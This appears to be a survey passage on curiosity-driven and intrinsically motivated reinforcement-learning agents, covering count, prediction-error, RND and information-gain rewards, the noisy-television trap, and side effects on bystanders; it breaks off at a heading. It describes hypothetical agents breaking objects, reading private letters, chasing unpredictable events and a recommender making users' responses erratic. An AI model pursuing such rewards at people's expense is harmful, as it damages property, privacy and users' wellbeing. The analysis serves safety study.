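# Side Effects and Human Neglect in Curiosity-Driven and Intrinsically Motivated AI Agents

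## Intrinsic rewards, side effects and neglect: the basic ideas

In artificial intelligence, intrinsic motivation is a family of methods for getting an agent to explore. An agent is a program or robot that observes its surroundings and acts on them. Designers usually reward it for progress on a task, such as scoring points in a game or delivering a parcel. An intrinsically motivated agent computes some or all of its reward from its own experience. It may be rewarded for meeting a situation it has rarely met, improving its predictions, or gaining control over what happens next. Such rewards can lead an agent to solutions it would otherwise never find, and they let it learn before anyone has set a task.

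None of these quantities refers to people. An agent might therefore pursue its intrinsic reward at the expense of the task, and it might damage things that people care about, because nothing in the reward penalizes the damage. Researchers have measured the effect on tasks fairly often but have rarely measured harm to people directly, and much of what follows about people rests on argument.

### Reinforcement learning and sparse rewards

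Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical score. At each time step, the agent is in some state (say, the positions of a robot and the furniture around it) and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, perhaps partly by chance, and the agent receives a numerical reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions based on the state is called its policy. Barto (2012) explains in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* that the agent adjusts its policy to collect as much reward as it can over the future, which may mean giving up some reward now for more later.

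Later rewards usually count for less. The agent maximises the expected value of the discounted sum

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives in twenty steps adds only about 1.2 to the sum. With γ = 0 the agent cares about the immediate reward alone.

To find out which actions earn the most reward, the agent has to try some that look worse than the best one it knows. Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the problem with a gambler facing a row of slot machines. A gambler who plays every machine equally learns the odds but wastes most of the coins, while one who settles early on a machine may miss a better one. A common compromise is to play the machine that has done best so far most of the time and a random one occasionally.

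Random trials work well when almost every action brings some reward, but they fail when rewards are sparse. The standard example is the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player scores only on finding an object or reaching the exit of a room. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2023) describes such games as almost impossible to solve by undirected exploration. If a reward lies at the end of one particular sequence of twenty moves, with four moves to choose from each time, random play finds it about once in a trillion attempts, and until then the agent has nothing to learn from. Designers can add small rewards along the way as hints, but Aubret and colleagues note that this takes expert knowledge and often introduces errors. For a navigation task, designing a good hint requires knowing the shortest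 path to the goal, which is what the agent is supposed to find.

### Adding an intrinsic reward

The usual remedy is to add a second reward to the one for the task:

r = r_extrinsic + β · r_intrinsic

The extrinsic reward encodes the designers' task. The intrinsic reward comes from the agent's own experience, whatever the task, and in this sum it acts as an exploration bonus with weight β. Setting β to zero gives an ordinary agent, and dropping the extrinsic term gives one that only explores. Designers can also shrink β as training goes on. This is useful because, as Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) point out in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the sum defines a different problem from the original one, so a bonus that persists may pull the trained policy away from the best solution to the task.

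The word "intrinsic" refers to what a reward depends on, not where it physically comes from. Barto stresses that the same learning procedure handles both intrinsic and extrinsic rewards. According to Aubret and colleagues, an extrinsic reward is a fixed function of the environment, while an intrinsic reward depends on comparing pieces of information with each other, "independently of their semantics". Under such a reward, an intact vase, a broken vase and a frightened person count as patterns of data that are more or less familiar, predictable or controllable. The agent will not necessarily hurt anyone, but the intrinsic term gives it no reason not to.

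Intrinsic rewards fall into three broad families. The first rewards the agent for novelty or surprise, meaning observations that it has seen rarely or failed to predict. The second rewards it for information, meaning observations that change its beliefs or improve its predictions. The third rewards it for control, meaning being where its actions can make a difference. Control is usually measured by empowerment, the maximum amount of information that the agent's actions can carry into its future states.

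Other authors classify intrinsic rewards differently. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists surveys that divide the field into knowledge and skill learning, or into surprise, novelty and skill learning. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, use the categories curiosity, entropy and competency, and place both prediction error and information gain under curiosity. For side effects, it is better to separate prediction error from information gain, because a source of pure chance can keep producing prediction errors after the agent has nothing left to learn from it (the "noisy television" problem).

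The comparison by Keller and colleagues also shows why researchers use these rewards. They built 24 intrinsic objectives into the same learning system and let each agent explore without guidance from the task reward. The agents then had to perform tasks using only the model of the world they had built up. On 25 simulated body-control tasks, agents trained with many of these objectives matched an agent trained on the task itself. In Craftax, a survival game with crafting and gathering, the best reached 51% of the task-trained agent's performance.

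### Three measures of information

Much of the literature expresses these drives in the language of information theory, and three quantities are enough to follow it. Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is, or equivalently how surprising it is on average:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A toss of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits, because the result is rarely a surprise. Watching a fair coin does not lower its entropy, so the thousandth toss is as uncertain as the first.

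Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. A fair die has an entropy of about 2.58 bits. Someone who learns that the roll was even still has three equally likely faces to choose from, or 1.58 bits of uncertainty, so the hint carried exactly 1 bit. The same formula can measure control. If X is the state of a lamp and Y is the position of its switch, flipped at random, a working switch carries 1 bit and a disconnected one carries none.

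The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]

Suppose someone believes that a coin is fair (Q) when it really lands heads 90% of the time (P). The divergence is about 0.53 bits, which is the average extra surprise per toss that the mistaken belief causes. Swapping P and Q gives 0.74 bits, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Researchers often use it to compare an agent's beliefs after an observation with its beliefs before. If the observation doesn't change the agent's beliefs, the divergence is zero, even if the observation seemed odd.

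### From animal curiosity to curious machines

The idea of intrinsic motivation came from psychologists' observations of animals. Barto recounts that hungry rats would sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and would cross electrified grids to reach one. This was evidence against an influential view in the 1940s that all behaviour serves bodily needs such as hunger, directly or by learned association. In 1950 the psychologist Harry Harlow introduced the term "intrinsic motivation" in a study of rhesus monkeys that worked for hours on mechanical puzzles without any reward.

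Daniel Berlyne did the most to identify what attracts a curious animal, and his candidates included novelty, surprise and complexity. He also distinguished perceptual curiosity, a pull towards new stimuli, from epistemic curiosity, a desire for knowledge, and he separated the search for a particular piece of information from a general appetite for stimulation. Kidd and Hayden (2015) review this work in *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity* and add that the field still has no widely accepted definition of curiosity. The interest in control has a separate origin in Robert White's 1959 argument that animals have a basic need to deal effectively with their environment.

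Berlyne held that moderate novelty attracts animals but too much repels them. Wu (2015), in *Computational Curiosity*, a book draft on curious agents, observes that most computational models instead assume that more stimulation means more curiosity. Most of these agents therefore lack the rough limit on exploration that animals have.

Ryan and Deci (2000), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations*, give the definition that computer scientists usually borrow, in which intrinsically motivated people do something "for its inherent satisfactions" and not for a separate result. They also report that tangible rewards for performing a task tend to undermine people's intrinsic motivation for it. The worry about artificial agents, known as crowding out, is the reverse, that the intrinsic reward will outweigh the task or the regard for people.

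In computing, Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, defined curiosity as the desire to improve a model that predicts how the environment reacts. An earlier design, which Schmidhuber (2010) dates to 1990, rewarded the agent in proportion to the model's errors. Schmidhuber (1991) pointed out that if part of the world is inherently unpredictable, the model keeps making errors there and the agent keeps returning to it. Schmidhuber instead rewarded the new agent for changes in the reliability of its predictions and added this to any external reward, as in the combined objective above. In a test world with 100 states and partly random reactions, the model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random search. The test measured only the quality of the predictions, not the agent's effects on its world.

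### The vase, and three different failures

The standard example of a side effect comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the designers reward it only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase, even if it gains little by doing so. Suppose the straight path takes eight steps, the detour takes ten, and the robot receives a reward of 1 on arrival, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. The straight path is then worth 0.923 and the detour 0.904, so a robot that maximizes discounted reward will knock over the vase.

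A designer who thinks of the vase can penalize the robot for breaking it, but rooms also contain sockets, walls and many other things. Amodei and colleagues write that an objective that covers one aspect of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference" about the rest. A side effect is a change to the world that the objective neither rewards nor penalizes. Amodei and colleagues expect such changes to be bad on average, because the current state of the world may already reflect what people prefer. General remedies called impact penalties penalize the agent for any change to the world relative to some baseline.

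An exploration bonus makes the problem in the vase example worse. If the vase is in a corner, well away from the robot's path, a robot with only the task reward has no reason to go near it. A novelty bonus gives the robot a reason to approach and break the vase, because it has not seen shards on a wet floor before. A common form of bonus is β/√N for the Nth encounter, so the robot receives β the first time it sees the shards and β/10 the hundredth time. The vase stays broken after most of the bonus has faded. This argument is based on the form of the reward. Whether a real robot would break the vase depends on β, how finely its sensors distinguish scenes, and what else in the room is new.

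Three kinds of failure are easy to confuse here. First, an intrinsic reward can displace the task, as when the robot stops to watch a flickering screen and never delivers the box, though it breaks nothing. Second, the robot can damage its surroundings, as when it delivers the box on time but breaks the vase on the way. Third, it can neglect people. Suppose it delivers the box and breaks nothing, but opens desk drawers on the way and photographs the letters inside because unread letters are new to it. An inventory of the room would show no change, but the owner of the letters would still have a legitimate complaint. The owner is a bystander, a person affected by an agent that was not built to serve them.

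A test for one of these failures can miss the others. The task score shows the missing box, and comparing the room before and after shows the broken vase, but neither shows what happened to the letters. A remedy for one failure may not fix the others either. Setting β to zero gets the box delivered and would probably keep the robot out of the drawers, but the robot still breaks a vase in its direct path. Amodei and colleagues acknowledge that damage to the surroundings is only a proxy for harm to the interests of others, and that an agent doesn't need to avoid a side effect everyone likes.

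Neglect also differs from crowding out, though neither involves hostility. Crowding out occurs when the designers include a penalty for disturbing people but a large bonus outweighs it, whereas neglect occurs when the objective leaves out people's interests entirely.

### Damage during learning and damage afterwards

Elsewhere in their paper, Amodei and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that might try out mopping strategies and put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. They treat this as a separate problem from the vase. The robot's objective may be sound, and more training would fix the mistake by teaching it about electricity. In the vase case the objective itself is flawed, so the harm remains "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data", and more training only makes the robot more efficient at pursuing that objective.

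Exploration bonuses blur this distinction because they change the objective so that the agent will try what it does not yet understand. Their effect on the finished policy depends on whether the bonus fades. Caron and colleagues prove that the information-based bonuses they study shrink to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain about its environment. The finished policy can then serve the task as if there had never been a bonus, though anything broken during training remains broken. Rewards for control need not fade. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, point out that such a reward still gives an agent an incentive when there is nothing new to learn, and they use it to make agents rebuild a simulated block world. An agent with this kind of reward changes its surroundings under its finished policy as well as during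 training.

Amodei and colleagues also suspected that agents which explore by a coherent plan could do more harm than agents which act at random, because they might follow a bad plan consistently instead of making a few bad moves. They offered no experiment to support this. Training in a simulator avoids most damage of this kind, and Keller and colleagues ran their agents for millions of steps in environments where breaking things harmed nobody. But simulators are incomplete, and Amodei and colleagues thought some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary.

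Concern about curious machines in particular is slightly older than their paper. Wu's 2015 draft ends its list of open problems with a paragraph on risk. Wu wrote that exploration can expose an agent to harm or cause undesirable consequences for others. Wu called for risk management to keep curious machines from harming themselves, and for ethical boundaries to keep them from intruding on the privacy of users or other agents, but offered no method for building either safeguard.

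## Rewards for novelty and surprise, and the noisy television

What a curious agent seeks depends on how its reward measures novelty. A reward that responds to everything can keep the agent watching meaningless noise. Designers have therefore tried to filter out the noise, but these filters may also screen out people.

### Counting visits

The simplest novelty reward is the count bonus from the vase example, β/√N, where N is the number of visits to a state. The bonus is β on the first visit and β/10 on the hundredth. Some designers use β/N instead, which falls to β/100 by the hundredth visit. According to *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the square-root bonus balances exploration against reward almost optimally when the world is small enough to list every state in a table, even if outcomes are highly random.

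Tables stop working once the agent has a camera. Exact images hardly ever recur, so nearly every count is 1. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) replaced the tally with a pseudo-count, which comes from a model that assigns a probability to each image. After the agent sees an image, the model updates and assigns it a somewhat higher probability. A large rise means that the image was unfamiliar. If ρ is the probability before the update and ρ′ the probability after it, the formula in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) reduces to

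pseudo-count ≈ 1/(ρ′/ρ − 1)

If the probability rises from 0.010 to 0.011, the pseudo-count is 10 and the bonus is about 0.32β.

The differences a count can register depend on how the designers define a state. If they use only the robot's position, an empty room and the same room with someone asleep in it are a single state, and so are a room with an intact vase and the same room with the vase in shards. If they use the whole image, a screen of static produces a new state at every step. A screen of 200 black or white pixels can show about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ different pictures, so the robot receives the full β each time it looks, but only β/10 for a corridor it has walked a hundred times. A pseudo-count may reduce this problem if its model learns to treat all static as similar.

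### Prediction error in learned features

A surprise reward is based on the difference between a prediction and what happens. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) objected to the obvious method, which is to predict the next camera image and use the error as the reward. An agent watching leaves in a breeze would keep making errors forever, although the leaves do not affect it. They divided the things that can change an agent's observations into those it controls, those it cannot control but that affect it (such as a car with another driver), and those it cannot control and that do not affect it (such as the leaves). They wanted a reward that ignored only the third group.

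Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module works as follows:

1. An encoder φ turns each image into a short list of numbers, its features.
2. An inverse model takes the features of two successive images and guesses which action the agent took between them. Training adjusts the encoder to make these guesses more accurate.
3. A forward model takes the current features and the chosen action and predicts the next features.
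4. The agent receives the forward model's error as its reward.

In symbols, with φ̂ for the predicted features and η for a scaling factor,

r_intrinsic = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

where s′ is the next state. Moving leaves reveal nothing about what the agent just did, so the encoder has no use for them.

Pathak and colleagues tested the module in a maze of nine rooms from the game Doom, where the only reward was for finding a vest. When the starting point was 270 steps from the vest, the curious agent always learned to reach it, while an agent without curiosity never did. At 350 steps, the curious agent succeeded in 66% of runs, and an agent that predicted raw pixels failed in all of them. The team then repeated the 270-step test with 40% of the agent's view replaced by white noise. The curious agent still achieved a perfect score, but the pixel-predicting agent, which had solved the task without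 noise, did much worse.

The encoder's training is narrower than the three-way division that motivated it, because it favours whatever helps to identify the agent's own actions, and another driver's car may not help. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that the features may omit important things that the agent cannot immediately affect. Pathak and colleagues count other agents, whose motion is "not only hard to predict but is also irrelevant", among the distractions a curious agent faces. Treating other agents as distractions makes sense if the aim is to find a vest, but the features behind the reward might then not represent a bystander at all.

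### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, measured novelty without predicting the future. They set up a neural network f with random weights and never trained it. A second network, f̂, learns to reproduce the first one's output on the images that the agent meets, and the agent's reward is the remaining difference:

r_intrinsic = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

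where x is the current image. The random outputs mean nothing in themselves. They work because a network usually makes smaller errors on inputs that resemble its training examples, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar image. In a check with handwritten digits, the error on a given digit fell as the second network trained on more examples of it.

Burda and colleagues distinguished four causes of prediction error: too little experience, randomness in what is being predicted, a model that is too simple or lacks necessary information, and training that fails to find the best available predictor. Only lack of experience is a good reason to explore. Random network distillation (RND) was meant to remove the errors due to randomness and inadequate models, because the target network f always gives the same output for the same image, and designers can make the predictor f̂ powerful enough to copy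 it.

On the game Montezuma's Revenge, the RND agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same learning method without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human player. Another agent, identical except that it had to predict the features of the *next* image, scored 400. Because the game sometimes repeated the player's previous action at random, this agent could never predict whether its next step would take it across the boundary between two rooms, and it settled into moving back and forth there.

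RND computes its bonus from one image at a time, so the bonus does not reflect how a scene came about or what will follow from it. Designers also cannot easily predict when the bonus will fade. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* notes that, unlike a count bonus, the RND bonus declines at a rate that depends on how the neural network learns.

### Curiosity without a task

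In a large-scale study, Burda and colleagues trained agents with surprise as their only reward in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two robot simulations and two mazes. They also removed the signal that a game had ended, because an agent can learn a lot about the task from that signal alone. Losing a life only returned the agent to the start of the game, which it could already predict well. The researchers compared four ways of representing images: raw pixels, the features of an untrained random network, the inverse-model features of Pathak and colleagues, and features from a network that compresses images.

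Agents with inverse-model features scored more points than random play in 75% of the Atari games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. Agents that used raw pixels did badly in every environment. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, hitting more bricks produced less familiar patterns, so the agent earned points as a by-product of seeking surprise. In Mario, the best agent discovered 11 levels. When curiosity-driven agents controlled both sides in Pong, the rallies grew so long that they broke the game's emulator.

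These results from 2018 reflect the design of the games as much as the effects of curiosity. Burda and colleagues suggested that game designers guide players by placing new things along the path to success, so seeking surprise often means playing well. In games without this connection, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agent could do worse than random play. No one designs a home or an office so that the most surprising action is useful.

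To show the weakness of surprise rewards, the researchers built a maze of nine rooms with a reward of 1 in the farthest room. Agents that received only this reward never found it, while agents that also received a surprise reward typically learned to reach it every time. They then added a television to the maze and gave the agents an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently.

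### A random pixel and a familiar corridor

A single pixel is enough to show why the television is so attractive. Suppose that the pixel is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability at each step, and that the agent predicts some value q between 0 and 1. Its expected squared error is

½q² + ½(1 − q)² = 0.25 + (q − 0.5)²

The term (q − 0.5)² comes from the agent's ignorance and shrinks to zero as the agent learns to predict 0.5. The 0.25 comes from the pixel's randomness and does not shrink. A corridor-wall pixel that is always white gives an error of (1 − q)², which falls to zero as the agent learns to predict 1. The agent then gets no reward from the corridor but still gets 0.25 per step from the random pixel.

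With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, watching the pixel forever is worth 0.25/(1 − 0.99) = 25 times the weight β. Suppose the robot could instead walk eight steps along a familiar corridor and deliver a box for a reward of 1, which ends the episode. The delivery is worth 0.923, so watching the pixel is the better choice whenever β is above about 0.037. If the reward adds up the errors on a screen of 200 such pixels, the threshold drops to about 0.0002.

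Bhaskara and Wang (2026) ran almost the same comparison in *Curiosity-Critic*. They gave an agent a grid of 900 cells, each displaying 200 black or white pixels. In one half of the grid, each cell's pattern stayed the same. In the other half, a cell showed a new random pattern on every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured how well the agent could predict the patterns in the learnable half.

| Agent | Final error in the learnable half (lower is better) |
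|---|---|
| Prediction error minus the true noise level | 1.74 |
| Prediction error minus a learned noise estimate | 1.86 |
| RND applied to the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Random movement | 2.35 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| RND applied to the displayed pattern | 6.84 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |

An agent with no knowledge that guessed 0.5 for every pixel would have an error of √(200 × 0.25), or about 7.07. The agent that sought prediction error therefore learned essentially nothing about the learnable half, which it stopped visiting within the first few thousand steps. The count-based agent spread its visits widely but ignored whether it could learn anything from a cell. Random movement did well partly because the grid had no obstacles, so it would probably compare less favourably in a building with doors.

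The two RND results show that a fixed target removes randomness from the outputs being predicted but not from the inputs. The target network always produces the same output for the same picture, but static never repeats a picture. Applying RND to the agent's position avoids this problem only because position leaves out the screen, along with everything else in the cell.

An RND agent can still succeed at its task when a noisy television is present. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), the television reduced the RND agent's success rate by about 11%, compared with 8% for an agent trained to reach goals. But the RND agent spent two to four times as long in the room with the television. It also covered 91% of the possible states, compared with 36% for the other agent, but watching the television itself increased coverage because each reading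 counted as part of a different state.

### When ignorance looks like noise

Researchers call the 0.25 aleatoric uncertainty, or irreducible noise, and they call the part that learning removes epistemic uncertainty, or ignorance. The distinction is clear for a fair pixel because its probabilities are known. But an agent sees only its errors, and some errors persist even when nothing in the world is random.

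Suppose a pixel strictly alternates between black and white. A predictor that remembers the last value makes no errors. A weaker model that can only output a fixed number does best by choosing 0.5, and its squared error stays at 0.25 forever, exactly as with the random pixel. A limited view can have the same effect. Suppose a lamp follows a regular timetable posted in the next room, is on half the time, and gives no clue to its next change. A robot that cannot see the timetable can do no better than predict 0.5.

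Burda and colleagues wrote in the large-scale study that a poor learning algorithm, too simple a model or missing information "can lead to exactly the same problem" as true randomness. An experiment in *Beyond Surprise* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2024) offers some support. The agents explored simulated rooms that contained objects but no added noise, and they received no reward for the task. With a single room, an RND agent found fewer objects than one that moved at random. Le and colleagues attribute this to the agent's limited view, which kept its prediction errors high almost everywhere.

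### The remote control

The Intrinsic Curiosity Module ignored white noise that appeared regardless of what the agent did, because its filter keeps whatever the agent influences. But if the agent can change a television's channel with a remote control, a new picture is evidence that the agent pressed the button. The inverse model has to identify this action, so the encoder learns to represent the picture. The forward model then has to predict the features of a randomly chosen picture, and it fails every time.

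Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, tested this in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders by adding an action that replaced the next frame of the game with random photographs. The trap caught both agents with inverse-model features and RND agents. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that RND remains vulnerable when a trap contains many new images.

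They also found such a trap in an unmodified game. In Bank Heist, the player drives a getaway car through a maze, robs banks and can drop dynamite. Each time the car leaves the maze and comes back, the banks reappear in random places. An agent with inverse-model features learned to keep driving in and out while dropping dynamite, because it could predict neither the explosions nor the new positions of the banks. Its score rose because banks sometimes appeared right on top of the car, but it explored much less of the maze, so the score alone gave a misleading picture of how well curiosity was working.

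The problem matters more for side effects when the agent's own actions cause the unpredictable events. An agent drawn to a television that runs by itself only has to watch, but here the reward encourages the agent to keep causing the events. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) describes this kind of noise as "actively induced by the agent". For example, glass breaks into different pieces each time, so a robot with a cupboard full of glasses could keep earning reward by breaking them. Nobody appears to have tested this, and the argument assumes that the robot can perceive the shards in enough detail to be surprised by them.

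### Subtracting the noise

One repair is to estimate how much of the error comes from chance and not pay for that part. The agents of Mavor-Parker and colleagues predict both the next image and the variance they expect around that prediction. For each pixel, the reward is

r_intrinsic = (actual value − predicted value)² − η · (predicted variance)

averaged over the image, where η sets the strength of the correction. With η = 1, an agent that has learned the fair pixel earns 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 on average, the same as in the learned corridor.

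In small grid worlds with an agent-controlled television, these agents explored almost as well as they did without one, while agents rewarded for plain prediction error explored far less. They also outperformed all the alternatives in Mario and Space Invaders when the television was present, but agents using RND or inverse-model features did better without it. In Bank Heist, adding the correction to an agent with inverse-model features made it explore more of the maze but score fewer points.

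With this correction, an agent may treat something learnable as noise before it has learned it. Training pushes the predicted variance towards whatever squared error remains, and early on, some of that error comes from the agent's ignorance. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee a clean separation of noise from ignorance, and that variance estimates can be unreliable in unfamiliar territory, where an explorer needs them most. The strength of the correction, η, also matters. For Mario and Space Invaders, they set it to 2 and allowed negative rewards. At that setting, a fair pixel with the correct variance would give a reward of −0.25, so the agent would do best to avoid unpredictable things.

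Bhaskara and Wang trained a separate network, called a critic, to estimate the error that will remain in each place after learning, and subtracted this estimate from the current error. Judging how hard a place is to predict is easier than predicting it, and the critic came within 5% of the true noise level after 400 steps. The agent spent 71% of the last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, compared with 95% for an agent that knew the true noise level. They have tested the method only on their grid. They note that the estimate includes errors that this particular model cannot reduce, so an agent with a weak model stops watching the alternating pixel without ever discovering its pattern.

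### Remembering surprises

Le and colleagues reward an agent for the novelty of its prediction errors rather than their size. The agent records the full pattern of differences between what it predicted and what it observed. A memory stores the patterns from the current episode, and a neural network learns to reconstruct patterns from all of training. The reward is the reconstruction error. A large surprise therefore brings little reward if it resembles earlier ones, and the designers hoped that the agent would soon get little reward from television static.

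They tested the idea in a maze where the agent carried the television and could watch white noise at any time instead of searching for a red box. Adding the memory to RND improved its performance by about 25%. Finding the box was worth 1, and the combined agent's average return was 0.9, compared with 0.85 for an agent with no curiosity. The memory weakened the agent's attraction to the noise, but the noise still produced the highest intrinsic reward of all the scenes they measured, including the red box.

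The gain was larger in a grid with moving balls, where the agent lost points for hitting them. On a scale where reaching the goal is worth about 100, RND averaged −14 alone and 71 with the memory. Le and colleagues suggest that curious agents may chase the balls instead of heading for the goal.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still described robust exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem, and proposed rewarding learning progress, the rate at which predictions improve. The agent in *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) covered an entire 256-by-256 grid that included a noisy region. It evidently did not get trapped in that region, though coverage alone does not measure how long it stayed there.

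### People as a source of noise

An agent that watches a noisy television is pursuing its reward correctly. Its designers wanted it to gain knowledge but rewarded it for prediction error, and the television produces the most prediction error. Making the agent better at prediction would not help because, as noted in the large-scale study, even an agent with a perfect model would seek out the most random events. This mismatch between the reward and its purpose does not by itself imply that the agent is hostile or dangerous.

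People are hard to predict too, so they might hold a curious agent's attention in the same way. The closest experiment is in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* (Kim, Sano and colleagues, 2020), which placed a simulated robot in the middle of a room, where it could only turn and look. Coloured spheres around it followed scripts. Some stood still, moved back and forth or wandered at random. Others imitated living things by chasing each other, approaching objects, copying another sphere or playing peekaboo by hiding when the robot looked at them.

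The researchers put the robot in a room with three randomly wandering spheres and one lifelike behaviour, and checked whether it spent unusually little time on the lifelike behaviour. A robot rewarded for prediction error fixated on the random spheres in all eight versions of the test. One rewarded for disagreement among several prediction models did so in seven, and an RND robot in four. A robot rewarded for a form of learning progress never did. It turned to the lifelike spheres early on, then paid them less attention once it could predict them.

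Noise drew the robot's attention away from the stand-ins for people, which were the learnable part of the room. This experiment did not test whether people can act as the noise, and no study seems to have done so with real people. Twelve adults took part in a pilot study, but only as viewers whose gaze the researchers compared with the robot's.

We can only speculate about what would happen if someone did. People are more predictable than random pixels, since much of what they do follows patterns, so a good model's errors would fall some way before levelling off. If the remaining error were still large, a surprise-seeking robot would keep watching. If the person's reactions to the robot were the unpredictable part, startling them could earn the robot as much reward as changing the channel on the television. Subtracting the noise would remove this incentive, along with any reward for attending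 to whatever the model could not predict about the person. With a correction as strong as η = 2, the robot might avoid people altogether. This could protect them from interference, but it would not help someone who needed the robot to notice them.

Recommender systems are programs that choose which videos or posts to show people. Mavor-Parker and colleagues warn that a curious agent in this role could find behaviours rewarding that its designers never intended, as happens with the noisy television. The agent would observe how the user responds to what it shows. If those responses remained erratic, they would keep producing prediction errors, and the agent could increase its reward by showing whatever made them harder to predict.

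## Rewards for information gain and learning progress

The methods in the previous section start from an agent's prediction errors and try to discount those due to chance. A more direct approach is to reward the agent for what it learns. Static on a television then no longer attracts the agent, even without a special filter, because the agent learns nothing from it, though it can still learn a great deal from people.

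### Three measures of learning

Suppose an agent is unsure how its world works and spreads its belief over possible values of some unknown parameters θ. An observation x changes this belief from a prior p(θ) to a posterior p(θ|x). The information gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior to the posterior. The agent does not know x before it acts, so it averages over the observations it might make:

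expected information gain = E[ D( p(θ|x) ‖ p(θ) ) ]

Caron and colleagues show that this expected gain equals the entropy of the next observation minus the entropy that would remain, on average, if the agent knew θ. For static on a screen, the two entropies are equal because knowing that the pixels are random does not help to predict them, so the expected gain is zero.

Learning progress is the fall in prediction error after the agent updates its model. It is easier to compute than information gain because the agent needs only a predictive model, not a distribution over θ.

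The third measure treats learning as compression. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, imagines an agent that stores everything it has observed and keeps looking for a shorter description of it. The agent's reward is the number of bits it saves:

r_intrinsic = C(old, h) − C(new, h)

where C is the length of the description that the old or new compressor gives of the history h. Both compressors have to work on the same history. Otherwise, the agent could appear to improve just by moving from a cluttered room to an empty one. If a pixel has alternated between black and white 1,000 times, an agent that discovers the rule can replace 1,000 bits with a few dozen. It earns the difference once. A dark room offers no such saving because it is already easy to describe, and static offers none because no shorter description exists.

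These measures overlap, but Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) note in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* that none of them includes the others. For example, compression progress counts the length of the model, so an agent that adopts a complicated model may gain information without making any compression progress.

### A coin with an unknown bias

Suppose the agent watches someone toss a coin whose probability of heads, θ, could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal likelihood. The sums are simpler in nats, which use natural logarithms (1 bit is about 0.693 nats). If the first toss lands heads, the agent's belief changes from a flat density of 1 to a sloping density of 2θ. The information gain is

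∫ 2θ ln(2θ) dθ = ln 2 − ½ ≈ 0.19 nats

with the integral running from 0 to 1, and tails gives the same result. Later tosses change the belief less. The nth toss yields about 1/(2n) nats, so the hundredth yields about 0.005. If the coin is in fact fair, the surprise stays at 1 bit per toss however long the agent watches. Over 1,000 tosses, the agent gains about 3 nats of information but collects about 693 nats of surprise.

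Learning progress shrinks even faster. On average over the possible biases, the first toss lowers the expected squared error of the next prediction by 0.028, from 0.250 to 0.222, while the tenth lowers it by only 0.0013.

The difference determines whether the robot delivers its box. It can walk eight steps and deliver the box for a discounted reward of 0.923. With γ = 0.99, each toss it stays to watch delays the delivery by one step and lowers that reward by about 0.009. If β = 1, the robot never leaves when its intrinsic reward is surprise, but when its intrinsic reward is information gain, it leaves after about fifty tosses and delivers the box late.

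*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proves a similar result for a machine with an alarm that may never ring. When the agent starts the machine, it must choose permanently between two modes. One reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then leaves the display dark. The other keeps the display flashing random digits and colours. An agent that maximizes surprise chooses the flashing display for every discount factor between 0 and 1, while an agent that maximizes information gain always chooses to find out about the alarm.

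The result depends on how the designers measure a change of belief. In another example from Viteri and colleagues, there are sixteen equally likely worlds. The agent can either learn at once which one it is in, or narrow the list to eight, then four, then two, and never learn which of the two is right. Information gain gives 4 bits for the first option and 3 for the second. If the designers instead add up the absolute changes in the probabilities, each halving earns 1, for a total of 3, while learning everything at once earns only 1.875. The agent then prefers the option that teaches it less, because that option has more steps.

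### Learning Progress Monitoring

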